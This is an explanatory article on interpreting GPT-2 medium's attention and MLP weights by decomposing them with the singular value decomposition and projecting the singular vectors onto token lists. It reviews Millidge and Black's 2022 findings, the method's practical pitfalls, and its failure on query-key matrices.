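# Interpretable singular vectors in transformer attention and MLP weights

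## How can a weight matrix be read as a list of words?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer's computation depends on its weights, which are large matrices of numbers adjusted during training. A person can't interpret any of these numbers on its own. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the matrices do. One technique, which takes little compute, uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, to split a weight matrix into simple pieces. It then translates each piece into the entries in the model's vocabulary that best match that piece. In November 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI safety company Conjecture tried this on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found that many of the strongest pieces produced lists of clearly related words.

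A weight matrix can be translated into words because of a few features of the transformer's design. These features are easiest to see in a concrete example, GPT-2 medium, the version with about 345 million parameters that Millidge and Black studied most closely.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the unembedding

GPT-2 splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries, most of which are English words or fragments of words. At each position, the model outputs a probability that each entry is the next token.

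The model looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix, which gives a vector of 1,024 numbers. That vector then goes through 24 blocks, each made up of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network). Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. At any depth, the vector at each token position is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

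After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector x by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has 1,024 rows and 50,257 columns. The product xW_U is a row of 50,257 scores, called logits. A softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. A token's logit is the dot product of x with that token's column of W_U, so a token scores high when x points in roughly the same direction as its column. In GPT-2, W_U is the transpose of the embedding matrix.

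From here on, x is a row vector and a matrix W sends it to xW. Elhage and colleagues use column vectors, so they write matrix products in the opposite order.

Elhage and colleagues point out that because layers add their outputs to the stream, one could rotate the whole 1,024-dimensional space, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. (They leave aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step at the start of each layer.) It is therefore more natural to interpret directions than individual coordinates, and the unembedding offers a way to associate words with a direction.

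### What attention heads and MLPs write

Each attention layer in GPT-2 medium has 16 heads working in parallel, which makes 384 heads in all. A head moves information from one position to another. For position i it works out how much weight A_ij to give to each position j up to and including i, using query and key matrices that do nothing else. It multiplies the residual-stream vector at each j by a value matrix W_V, of size 1,024 × 64, which squeezes the vector into 64 numbers. It adds up these short vectors according to the weights A_ij, multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O, of size 64 × 1,024, and adds the result to the stream at position i:

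head output at i = Σⱼ A_ij xⱼ W_V W_O

The head takes a weighted sum over positions between multiplying by W_V and multiplying by W_O, but the result would be the same if it took the sum after W_O. The two matrices therefore act only through their product W_V W_O, the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. The individual columns and rows of W_V and W_O have no fixed meaning, because replacing W_V with W_V R and W_O with R⁻¹W_O, for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R, can change them drastically without changing the head's output. The OV matrix has about a million entries, but its rank is at most 64 because the head's value vectors have only 64 dimensions.

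The MLP works on one position at a time. Leaving out bias terms, it computes

MLP(x) = f(xW_in) W_out

where W_in has size 1,024 × 4,096, W_out has size 4,096 × 1,024, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each of the 4,096 intermediate numbers separately. Each of those numbers is the activation of a neuron. A neuron has one column of W_in, whose dot product with x determines how active it is, and one row of W_out, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

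W_in and W_out can't be merged into a single matrix as W_V and W_O can, because the nonlinearity f is applied between them. For the same reason, rotating the 4,096 neurons generally changes what the MLP computes. This makes neurons a more obvious first place to look for meaning than the coordinates of the residual stream.

### From intermediate states to weights

The unembedding converts the final state of the residual stream into a score for each token. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied it to intermediate states in *interpreting GPT*. This method, called the logit lens, takes the residual stream after a middle block, treats it as if it were the final state, and shows which tokens score highest. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, but by the middle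 layers the guesses were usually sensible. After the words "model with 175", intermediate layers favoured "million", the model's final prediction was a comma, and the true continuation was "billion".

The logit lens was not guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate its states at every layer and still carry out the same computation, and the lens would then produce gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, successive layers tend to keep the same basis because a layer that only adds to its input leaves most of it unchanged by default, and because weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over one big one. These pressures don't guarantee a shared basis in every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and attributes this to representational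 drift, meaning that the same feature can be represented differently from one layer to the next. Even on GPT-2, nostalgebraist expected the activations to hold information that never shows up as scores over tokens.

The lens can also be applied to weights. It works on any vector of 1,024 numbers, and each row of W_out and each column of W_in is such a vector. Token projection, as the term is used here, means multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding and listing the highest-scoring tokens. It requires no input text, since the model is not run.

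### Neurons, one at a time

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) applied this projection to the output vectors of MLP neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They compared the top token of each neuron's output vector with the token that came next in the training text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11, agreement rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from the model's vocabulary. They acknowledge that the projection "naïvely" assumes that all layers share one space, and suggest that the lower layers may not.

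The clearest account of what a projected weight vector tells you comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Suppose a neuron with activation m adds m times its output vector v to the stream. Then

(x + mv)W_U = xW_U + m(vW_U)

so the neuron shifts the logit of each token w by m(v·e_w), where e_w is w's column in the unembedding, and before normalisation it multiplies that token's probability by exp(m v·e_w). The term v·e_w depends only on the weights. The activation m depends on the text, but it is the same for every token, so as long as m is positive the ranking of tokens is fixed in advance. That is why one can write down the list without running the model. The equation covers only the direct effect, though. Later blocks also respond to what the neuron wrote, and the list leaves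 all of that out.

To test whether the lists are meaningful, Geva and colleagues sampled 10 output vectors from each of GPT-2's 12 layers and asked graduate students in natural language processing to look for patterns among each vector's top 30 tokens. A pattern had to cover at least 4 tokens. One list included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi"; another consisted of relative pronouns. On average, 37% of the tokens belonged to a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the 16-layer Wikipedia model, the average was 55.1%, compared with 22.7% for random vectors.

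So the lists are well above chance, but rather messy. A vector could count as having a concept even if 26 of its 30 tokens were unrelated, and in GPT-2 nearly two thirds of the tokens fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed patterns because they judged words and fragments without context. I think this is probably only partly right, because they judged the random vectors the same way, and the lack of context cannot explain why so much of each list is noise.

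The summed output of a whole MLP layer was harder to read than its parts. When the same annotators read the summed output in GPT-2, the share of tokens that fitted a pattern fell to 11.8%, not counting patterns of stopwords and punctuation.

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended token projection to every weight matrix in the model. The justification is slightly different for a column of W_in, because the model takes the column's dot product with the stream instead of adding the column to it. The column's token list therefore shows which token embeddings would activate the neuron most. For attention heads, they multiplied the OV matrix by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other, which gives a score for every pair of input and output tokens. In hand-picked heads of GPT-2 medium, the top pairs had to do with gender, geography,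 parts of words and so on. They also ran the model on 60 film reviews and found that the token lists of the most active weight vectors overlapped more with the list for the state the layer produced than with the list for a randomly chosen state. This is modest evidence that the static lists are related to what the model computes when it runs.

The neuron examples are less representative. Dar and colleagues drew them at random, but only from the roughly one in twenty neurons whose input and output vectors shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens.

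Millidge and Black tried the published code for this kind of reading. They called the headline results cherry-picked and wrote that most neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron's list mixed several unrelated themes. The cherry-picking charge fits the filtered examples of Dar and colleagues better than it fits the 37% figure, which came from a random sample. Millidge and Black were also reporting an impression from browsing, and not everyone shares it. A later paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), compares neurons favourably with sparse autoencoders, a popular rival method that trains a separate network to re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set.

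A standard explanation for mixed neurons is superposition. A model may need to represent more features than it has dimensions, and it can do so by giving them directions that are not quite orthogonal, which causes some interference. If GPT-2 does this, its features are directions spread over many neurons, and reading one neuron at a time doesn't isolate them. Millidge and Black wanted a different set of directions to read.

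### The singular value decomposition

Elhage and colleagues had already run into a version of this problem with attention. The full table of token pairs for one head has about 2.5 billion entries, and they hoped that some matrix decomposition would summarise it. The SVD is the natural one to try first. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The uᵢ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the vᵢ. The singular values σᵢ are positive, and the sum lists them from largest to smallest; the position i in that order is the singular index. Applying W to a vector x gives

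xW = Σᵢ σᵢ(x·uᵢ)vᵢᵀ

Each piece multiplies the component of x along uᵢ by σᵢ and writes the result along vᵢ. So uᵢ is a read direction and vᵢ is a write direction. If x has a component of 0.2 along uᵢ and σᵢ is 5, the piece contributes a vector of length 1 along vᵢ.

No unit vector produces a longer output from W than u₁ does. Among unit vectors at right angles to u₁, none produces a longer output than u₂, and so on down the list. Keeping only the first k pieces gives the best rank-k approximation to W, as measured by total squared error. The first few pieces are therefore a sensible choice when there is time to look at only a few.

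For an attention head, the SVD also removes an arbitrary choice. Dar and colleagues split each head into 64 pairs, each with one column of W_V and one row of W_O, but the matrix R from earlier can change those pairs without changing the head. The singular vectors come from the product W_V W_O, so R doesn't affect them. They are unique up to flipping the signs of uᵢ and vᵢ together, unless two singular values are equal.

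The SVD does not guarantee that the pieces mean anything. Millidge and Black hypothesized that training aligns the directions on which a matrix acts most strongly with the features the model uses. But singular vectors must be orthogonal, and features in superposition are not, so a singular vector could easily be a blend of several features. The number of pieces also cannot exceed the rank of the matrix, even if the matrix handles more features than that. A further limitation for the MLP is that the SVD treats W_in and W_out separately and ignores the nonlinear function between them.

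Only vectors that live in the residual stream have a token projection, and that settles which side of each matrix one can read in GPT-2 medium:

| Matrix | Size | Most pieces possible | Read directions uᵢ | Write directions vᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV matrix, one per head | 1,024 × 1,024 | 64 | in the residual stream | in the residual stream |
| W_in, one per block | 1,024 × 4,096 | 1,024 | in the residual stream | patterns over neurons |
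| W_out, one per block | 4,096 × 1,024 | 1,024 | patterns over neurons | in the residual stream |

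## How is a singular vector turned into a token list?

Millidge and Black's recipe is short. For one weight matrix of GPT-2 medium, it goes like this:

1. Get the matrix. W_in and W_out need no preparation. For an attention head, cut the head's 64 columns out of the value weights and its 64 rows out of the output weights, and multiply the two to get the OV matrix.
2. Compute the SVD and sort the pieces by singular value, largest first.
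3. Keep the singular vectors on the side that lives in the residual stream: the write directions vᵢ for an OV matrix or for W_out, and the read directions uᵢ for W_in.
4. Multiply each vector by the unembedding W_U to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens.
5. Sort the scores. Read the ten or so tokens at the top, then the ten or so at the bottom.

For an OV matrix one could also read uᵢ, but the write side is the natural choice because it shows what the head adds to the stream. (Step 1 needs small changes for newer models with gated MLPs or grouped-query attention.)

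For a write direction, the scores have the same meaning as for a single neuron. Given the input x, piece i changes the logit of token w directly by

σᵢ (x·uᵢ) (vᵢ·e_w)

before the final layer normalisation, where e_w is again the token's column in the unembedding. For a head, the attention weight multiplies this as well. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, describe the same sum in the language of attention: σᵢuᵢ acts as a key, x acts as a query, and their dot product determines how much of vᵢ goes into the stream.

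The token list for a read direction of W_in means the same thing as the list for a single column of W_in. If "judge" and "court" top the list, the MLP responds to something near those tokens' vectors, but the list doesn't show what the MLP then writes.

### A worked example

Take a toy model whose residual stream has three dimensions instead of 1,024. It has five tokens, and one attention head whose value vectors have two dimensions instead of 64. The head's OV matrix has these rows:

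(3, 4, 0)
(−2.4, 1.8, 0)
(0, 0, 0)

The first row is 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the second is 3 × (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The vectors in parentheses have length 1 and are at right angles, so the rows give the SVD directly. The first piece has σ₁ = 5, read direction u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and write direction v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The second has σ₂ = 3, u₂ = (0, 1, 0) and v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0).

To project v₁, take its dot product with each token's vector. For "fire", which has the vector (1, 1, 0), the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.40. The full set of scores is:

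| Token | Token vector | Score on v₁ | Score on v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire | (1, 1, 0) | 1.40 | −0.20 |
| flame | (0.6, 1.2, 0) | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| law | (−1, 1, 0) | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ice | (−1, −0.8, 0) | −1.24 | 0.32 |

The list for v₁ starts with "fire" and "flame" and ends with "ice", so a reader would probably label it "heat and cold". In the list for v₂, "law" scores far above every other token.

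The raw scores are dot products, so they depend on the lengths of the token vectors as well as their directions. Dividing each score by the length of its token vector gives the cosine of the angle between the token vector and the singular vector. Using cosines doesn't change the order for v₁ here, but it can reorder a list when two scores are close. Millidge and Black used plain dot products for their lists.

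A token list, even a tidy one, can also leave out much of a singular vector's direction. Millidge and Black turned a singular vector's top tokens back into a direction and compared it with the original. The cosine similarity was only about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees, and they didn't know why.

### Why a head has at most 64 pieces

The OV matrix has rank at most 64, because every output of a head is a combination of the 64 rows of its output matrix. At least 960 of the OV matrix's 1,024 singular values are therefore zero.

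A solver given the full 1,024 × 1,024 array still returns 1,024 singular vectors. Rounding errors make the last 960 singular values tiny rather than exactly zero, and the output doesn't mark their vectors as meaningless. In the toy model, the third write direction is (0, 0, 1). Its list puts "the" first with a score of 1.00, although the head can't write anything in that direction. A real head has 960 such directions, and the solver's choice among them is arbitrary, so the token lists should stop at the 64th vector.

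One can avoid the problem, and save a lot of computation, by never multiplying the two thin matrices together. A QR decomposition writes a tall matrix as the product of a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and a small square matrix R. Apply it to the value matrix and to the transpose of the output matrix:

W_V = Q₁R₁ and W_Oᵀ = Q₂R₂

Then

W_V W_O = Q₁ (R₁R₂ᵀ) Q₂ᵀ

The matrix in brackets is only 64 × 64. If its SVD is AΣBᵀ, the head's read directions are the columns of Q₁A, its write directions are the columns of Q₂B, and its singular values are those in Σ. This is exact up to rounding because multiplying by Q₁ or Q₂ preserves lengths and angles, so the columns of Q₁A and Q₂B are still perpendicular unit vectors.

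The number of operations in an SVD of an n × n matrix grows as n³, while a QR decomposition of an n × r matrix takes on the order of nr² operations. For GPT-2 medium the ratio is (1,024/64)², or 256. The difference hardly matters for a single head of a small model, but it adds up over hundreds of heads and grows as models get wider. TransformerLens, an open-source Python library for interpretability research, provides a class for such products, *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*. According to its documentation, the full product takes a lot of computation and GPU memory.

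W_in and W_out have no such shortcut, because they are not products of thinner matrices.

### Both ends of the list

A read direction u and its write direction v can flip sign together, because

σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ = σuvᵀ

In the toy model, a solver could equally well return v₁ = (−0.6, −0.8, 0), which would put "ice" at the top of the list with 1.24 and "fire" at the bottom with −1.40. Someone who read only the top of the list would then label the same direction "cold" on one computer and "heat" on another. A single head with 64 pieces has 2⁶⁴ equally valid combinations of signs.

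Millidge and Black encountered this when they removed one component from a head and decomposed the remainder. Some of the remaining vectors had flipped signs, so they had to print both ends of every token list to show that only one vector was missing. They call the two ends the positive and negative singular vectors, and sometimes the positive and negative singular values. The second name is misleading because singular values are never negative.

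The model can use both ends of the list, which is a better reason to read both than the solver's arbitrary choice of sign. The coefficient x·uᵢ can be positive or negative. If x·u₁ is 0.2 in the toy model, the first piece adds v₁ to the stream, which raises the logit of "fire" by 1.40 and lowers that of "ice" by 1.24. If x·u₁ is −0.2, the piece adds −v₁ and the effects are reversed. A neuron in GPT-2 differs because its activation function never goes below about −0.17. Whenever the neuron is strongly active, it adds its output vector with a positive sign, so the bottom of its list matters much less.

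The two ends of the list may have opposite meanings, hold two unrelated themes, or hold a theme at one end and noise at the other. A model might also use only one sign of a direction, with x·uᵢ > 0 for almost all inputs. One end of the list would then describe an effect that rarely occurs, but you can't determine whether this is the case from the weights of one matrix.

A fixed sign convention helps when comparing token lists computed on different machines. One option is to flip the signs of each pair of read and write directions, if necessary, so that the token with the largest absolute score has a positive score. Both directions must flip together, because flipping only one would change the sign of the piece of the weight matrix they form.

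### When two singular values are nearly equal

Flipping a singular vector's sign does little harm if one reads both ends of the token list. Equal singular values are a worse problem because the directions themselves are then not unique.

Suppose that the second singular value in the toy model were 5, like the first. Define two new write directions, v₊ = (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and v₋ = (v₂ − v₁)/√2, and define u₊ and u₋ in the same way. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

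5u₊v₊ᵀ + 5u₋v₋ᵀ = 5u₁v₁ᵀ + 5u₂v₂ᵀ

The new vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so they give an SVD as valid as the old one, but with different token lists. On v₊, "law" scores 1.13, "flame" 1.10 and "fire" 0.85. On v₋, "ice" scores 1.10 and "law" 0.85, with "fire" last at −1.13. A reader would call both lists mixed and might conclude that the head had no clean directions, even though the same matrix also has an SVD with clean ones. Any other rotation of the pair is equally valid, because the matrix determines the plane that v₁ and v₂ span but not which pair of perpendicular unit vectors to use within it.

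Exact ties are very unlikely in trained weights. Near-ties are more of a concern, because a small change to the matrix can then turn the vectors a long way. Suppose that the change adds ε(u₁v₂ᵀ + u₂v₁ᵀ) to the matrix, where ε is a small number. The first write direction turns towards v₂ by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2ε/(σ₁ − σ₂)

With ε = 0.1 and the original singular values of 5 and 3, the angle is about 3 degrees and the list barely changes. If the singular values are 5 and 4.8, the same change turns the vector by 22.5 degrees. The list becomes "flame" 1.31, "fire" 1.22 and "law" 0.72, so "law", which was irrelevant before, is now noticeable. If the singular values are equal, the angle is 45 degrees however small ε is.

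A reader raised this in the comments under Millidge and Black's post, which included a plot of the singular values of one OV matrix. Nearly all of them looked to be either about 10 or about 0. The reader pointed out that, in that case, the vectors with values near 10 were probably heavily mixed together, and only the space they spanned was well defined. Millidge and Black acknowledged that the plot was misleading. Its axis ran past index 64, where the values drop almost to zero, and on a logarithmic scale that drop flattened everything before it. They replotted only the first 64 values, which fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with a steeper fall over the first few. They thought none of these values was close enough to its neighbours to cause instability. They added that the spectrum looked much the same in other heads, and that the singular values of the MLP matrices followed a power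 law.

The reply addresses the reader's original worry, but the singular values are closer together than "well spaced" might suggest. If they start at about 10, which is the reader's estimate from the first plot, and reach 0.6 at index 64, then each is on average about 4% smaller than the one before, the same gap as between 5 and 4.8 in the toy example. Whether this gap is enough to keep the vectors from mixing depends on the size of the disturbance. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has a relative error of around one part in ten million, which is far too small to mix them. A difference of a few percent in the weights, which a somewhat longer training run might produce, could be enough. But the disturbance in the toy example is aimed exactly at one pair of vectors. Random noise spread over a million weights has only a small component in any one pair, so it would have to be larger overall to have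 the same effect.

In the MLP matrices, singular vectors are more likely to mix with their neighbours at high indices, where the relative gaps between singular values are smaller. If the k-th singular value is proportional to k^(−a) for some constant a, the relative gap to the next value is about a/k, which is ten times smaller at index 100 than at index 10. A messy token list at a high index could therefore come from a blend of neighbouring vectors with cleaner lists.

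An easy way to check any list that matters is to add a little random noise to the matrix, decompose it again, and see whether the list stays much the same. If it doesn't, it makes more sense to report the group of neighbouring vectors together, because their individual lists are largely arbitrary.

### Layer normalisation

The recipe so far treats each matrix as if it acted on the residual stream directly. In GPT-2, every attention layer and every MLP first applies layer normalisation, and so does the unembedding. For a stream vector x, it computes

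LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / std(x) + β

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 1,024 coordinates of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The formula contains a scaling by γ, a centring step and a division, and each has a different effect on the token lists.

We can merge the scaling by γ into the next matrix, W, by multiplying each row of W by the matching coordinate of γ, and we can merge β into the bias in a similar way. The TransformerLens notes *further comments* call this folding and argue that it never makes sense to treat W and the layer-norm weights as separate objects.

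The argument for folding γ into W is strong for singular vectors. Doubling a coordinate of γ and β and halving the matching row of every matrix that reads from that layer norm leaves the model's computation exactly the same, but changes the SVD of the unfolded matrix. Its singular vectors therefore depend partly on an arbitrary split of scale between γ and W, much as individual columns of W_V depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. Folding removes this dependence. It affects OV matrices and W_in, which read from the stream, but not W_out, which reads from neurons.

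The final layer norm has its own γ, and folding it into the unembedding changes every list, including those for W_out. If this γ is (0.5, 1, 1) in the toy model, the scores on v₁ become 1.14 for "flame", 1.10 for "fire", 0.50 for "law" and −0.94 for "ice". The theme stays the same, but the top two tokens swap places and "law" rises.

The centring step subtracts the mean of x from all its coordinates, which removes the component of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Anything a layer writes along that direction has no effect on later layers or on the logits. Subtracting the mean of each row of W_O and W_out from that row removes this component from the weights in advance. In the toy model, centring v₁ gives roughly (0.13, 0.33, −0.47), so "the" falls from 0 to −0.47 and replaces "ice" as the lowest token. The effect is usually much smaller in 1,024 dimensions than in three, but centring can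 still change a singular vector that lies close to the removed direction.

The *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module in TransformerLens can also centre the unembedding by subtracting the average token column from every column. This shifts all the scores in a list by the same amount, so a token's score may change sign, but the order of the tokens and the model's output probabilities stay the same.

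Only the division by the standard deviation can't be folded into the weights, because it depends on x. If the piece is too small to change the standard deviation much, then for the direct effect on the logits, the division multiplies all the scores at one position by the same positive number, so the order of the list doesn't change.

Researchers handle layer norm in different ways. Millidge and Black set it aside in their description of the method. Ferrando and Voita apply it to x first and then decompose the product W_V W_O. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which studies CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, folds layer norm into the attention weights before decomposing them. Folding has the best justification, because the result depends only on what the model computes. If the aim is to measure how readable the directions are, choosing whichever treatment gives the most readable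 lists would bias the result.

### One embedding matrix or two

GPT-2's unembedding matrix is the transpose of its embedding matrix. The token list for a read direction of W_in therefore shows both which input tokens' embeddings align with that direction and which output tokens a residual stream vector along it would make more likely.

Many other models learn separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Write directions should then go through the unembedding, since that is what turns them into logits. For read directions, the choice is less clear and depends on the layer. In the first block, the stream is still close to the input embeddings, so the embedding matrix is the better guide to what would activate the direction. Near the end of the model, the stream has to be in a form that the unembedding can turn into a prediction, so the unembedding makes more sense. In the middle, either matrix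 could be misleading, so printing both lists is useful.

The two meanings can differ even in GPT-2. Folding the final layer norm's γ into the unembedding rescales its rows but not the embedding's columns, so the two matrices no longer match.

### Solvers and devices

Two people can follow the same steps on the same model and still get different singular vectors. According to the documentation of PyTorch's SVD function, *torch.linalg.svd*, the vectors may differ across hardware and software because either sign is valid. When singular values repeat, any rotation within the shared space is also valid, according to the documentation of the older *torch.svd*. PyTorch uses different SVD algorithms on a CPU and a GPU, so the vectors can differ even on one computer.

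PyTorch's SVD function accepts only 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, so a model stored in 16 bits has to be converted first. The conversion doesn't undo the rounding from when the weights were saved. That rounding is far coarser than the rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, so near-ties are less trustworthy in these models.

The TransformerLens tool *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter* carries out the first three steps of the recipe. It takes a model, a layer number and a matrix type (the OV matrix of a chosen head, W_in or W_out). It returns the top singular vectors, ten by default, for the user to plot as token tables. The example in its documentation is head 10 of layer 22 in GPT-2 medium, which is also the first head that Millidge and Black display.

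The documentation warns that numerical instability makes results inconsistent across devices. If the OV singular values are as well spaced as Millidge and Black reported, most of the differences among a head's leading vectors are probably sign flips, which don't matter if you read both ends of the token ranking. Real rotations are more likely among the lower-ranked singular vectors of the MLP matrices, where the gaps between singular values are small.

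The library's default settings also don't reproduce the original post very well. By default, TransformerLens folds layer norm into the weights when it loads a model, so the tool decomposes a different matrix from the one in GPT-2's published files. This is a likely cause of the mismatch. To replicate the 2022 lists, one should turn off the weight processing, starting with the `fold_ln` option. Someone who wants the directions that best describe the model's computation has good reason to leave folding on, though the lists will differ.

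## What did the original study of GPT-2 find?

Millidge and Black reported that about 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors are highly interpretable in the later blocks of GPT-2 medium. They concluded that training aligns the strongest directions of each matrix with meaningful directions in the residual stream. Later work has built on this study. *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) cites their post for the milder claim that singular vectors "often form interpretable token clusters", and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) proposes an interpretability method that relies on the SVD of MLP matrices.

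The figure of 50 is best read as a rough summary for the MLP matrices, because it matches neither of the study's two systematic counts and neither count includes attention heads. Millidge and Black labelled the first 40 directions of each W_in by hand, and had GPT-3, a larger language model from OpenAI, label the first 30 directions of W_in and W_out. For attention heads, they gave examples and their impressions from browsing, and wrote that the lists often start to degrade around the 30th vector.

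### Five heads in one block

The main examples for attention all come from block 22. Millidge and Black count from zero, so this is the 23rd of 24 blocks, and its heads are numbered 0 to 15. They discuss five of them:

| Head | Common thread | Themes of individual vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | reading, writing and media | writing (2nd), recording (3rd and 4th), journals, newspapers and reading (5th and 6th), social media, especially Twitter (7th) |
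| 15 | organisations and groups | playing (2nd), musicians, theatre and film-makers (3rd), organisations and teams (5th) |
| 8 | places | countries, cities and localities, plus one vector about computer operating systems |
| 3 | none | frost and cold, water and rain, ice and hunting, killing and the undead, dogs and other animals |
| 2 | none | a few punctuation patterns, with most of the rest unreadable |

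The first singular vector usually has no theme. In heads 10 and 15, its list consists of very common words. In head 3, the list seemed to consist of the rarest tokens in the vocabulary. That was probably right, because a reader later spotted "GoldMagikarp" and "Skydragon" among them, and both are now known to have hardly ever appeared in the training text.

The five heads are a small sample of the 384, and they come from a part of the network where the lists are unusually easy to read. But Millidge and Black included head 2, which is evidence against their claim, and published a notebook where anyone can look up the other 379.

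### Opposite concepts at the two ends

The earlier toy example of fire and ice is based on a real singular vector from head 3. That vector has fire words at one end of its token list and ice words at the other. Millidge and Black call such a pair antipodal.

The two ends of a singular vector usually don't seem to be true opposites. In the study, they more often covered different aspects of one broad subject, such as hearing at one end and listening at the other. For the first vector, the two ends were almost always the most frequent and least frequent tokens.

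Their explanation for the opposites has to do with interference. Suppose the residual stream contains a "fire" feature with strength a and an "ice" feature with strength b, and that the two point in opposite directions along u. Then x·u = a − b, and the piece writes

σ(a − b)v

to the stream. As in the toy example, the sign decides which words the head promotes. If fire and ice are present with equal strength, they cancel and this piece writes nothing. One direction can therefore serve two concepts cheaply as long as they rarely occur together, and Millidge and Black thought opposites would satisfy this condition. They also suggested that the model's activations might contain the same opposed pairs, but had not tested it.

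The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. The study gives no count of how many vectors have opposed ends, and a text about heat may well mention cold too. One commenter suspected that the distinction between positive and negative ends was misleading, and recommended non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds a matrix by adding pieces that can't cancel each other out.

Another commenter pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an old method for searching documents, gives similar results without a neural network. It applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document, and the resulting dimensions also have recognisable themes. The commenter recalled, but could not find a reference to confirm, that both ends of a dimension often made sense and were sometimes opposites. If so, an antipodal pair may reflect which words occur together in text more than how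 a transformer avoids interference.

### One theme per head, many per MLP matrix

In heads 10, 15 and 8, the vectors divide up one broad subject, a pattern Millidge and Black saw often. In head 5 of block 19, for example, the subject was law, and separate vectors related to lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. *Traveling Words* (2023), which covers the input side of OV matrices as well as the output side, also describes a head whose vectors mostly relate to jobs or industries.

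In the MLP matrices, each singular vector usually had a single clear theme, but neighbouring vectors had little to do with each other. In one W_in, for example, the third vector was about politics and the fourth about online businesses. When Millidge and Black call MLPs more polysemantic than heads, they mean the matrix as a whole, not its individual singular vectors.

Millidge and Black suggest this is because the model has only 24 MLPs, so each has to deal with many subjects, whereas its 384 heads can specialise. A commenter proposed that the size of the matrices matters more than their number. If a large matrix handles many more features than it has dimensions, its singular vectors will miss most of them, while a low-rank head may handle few enough features for the SVD to separate them well. Millidge and Black replied that if the model packs similar features close together, a singular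 vector may at least capture a useful average of them. They accepted that the model might be using combinations of several singular vectors, which their method can't rule out.

Part of the contrast comes from comparing a single head with a whole MLP matrix. The 16 heads of a block together have as many pieces as W_out (16 × 64 = 1,024), so the fair comparison is between an MLP matrix and all the heads of a block. Together, the heads of block 22 also cover many unrelated subjects, including media, organisations, places and animals. Still, training seems to sort the attention pieces by subject, so that related ones often end up in the same head. The architecture doesn't require this, and head 3 shows that it doesn't always happen.

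Millidge and Black warn that they did not test these contrasts quantitatively. W_out also seemed less readable to them than W_in, but the GPT-3 labels suggested that this difference was mainly a quirk of GPT-2 medium.

### The failure on query-key matrices

The method did not work on the matrices that determine where a head attends. A head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, each of size 1,024 × 64. Leaving out biases and a constant scale factor, the score for attending from position i to position j is

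xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ·uₖ)(xⱼ·vₖ)

where the right-hand side uses the SVD of the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Each piece checks for one direction at position i and another at position j, and adds to the score when both are present. Nothing here writes to the stream, but uₖ and vₖ are both residual-stream directions, so token projection still gives a list for each. In the post, Millidge and Black report much less success with these lists than with the others. In the comments, the verdict was blunter: no success at all.

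They think this is because the matrices do mostly syntactic work. Their example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. It follows the same rule for every token, so no particular set of words should stand out. Position is another likely reason. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the token embeddings, and a head that always attends to the previous token can use those vectors alone. There is no reason to expect that projecting a positional direction onto the vocabulary would give related words.

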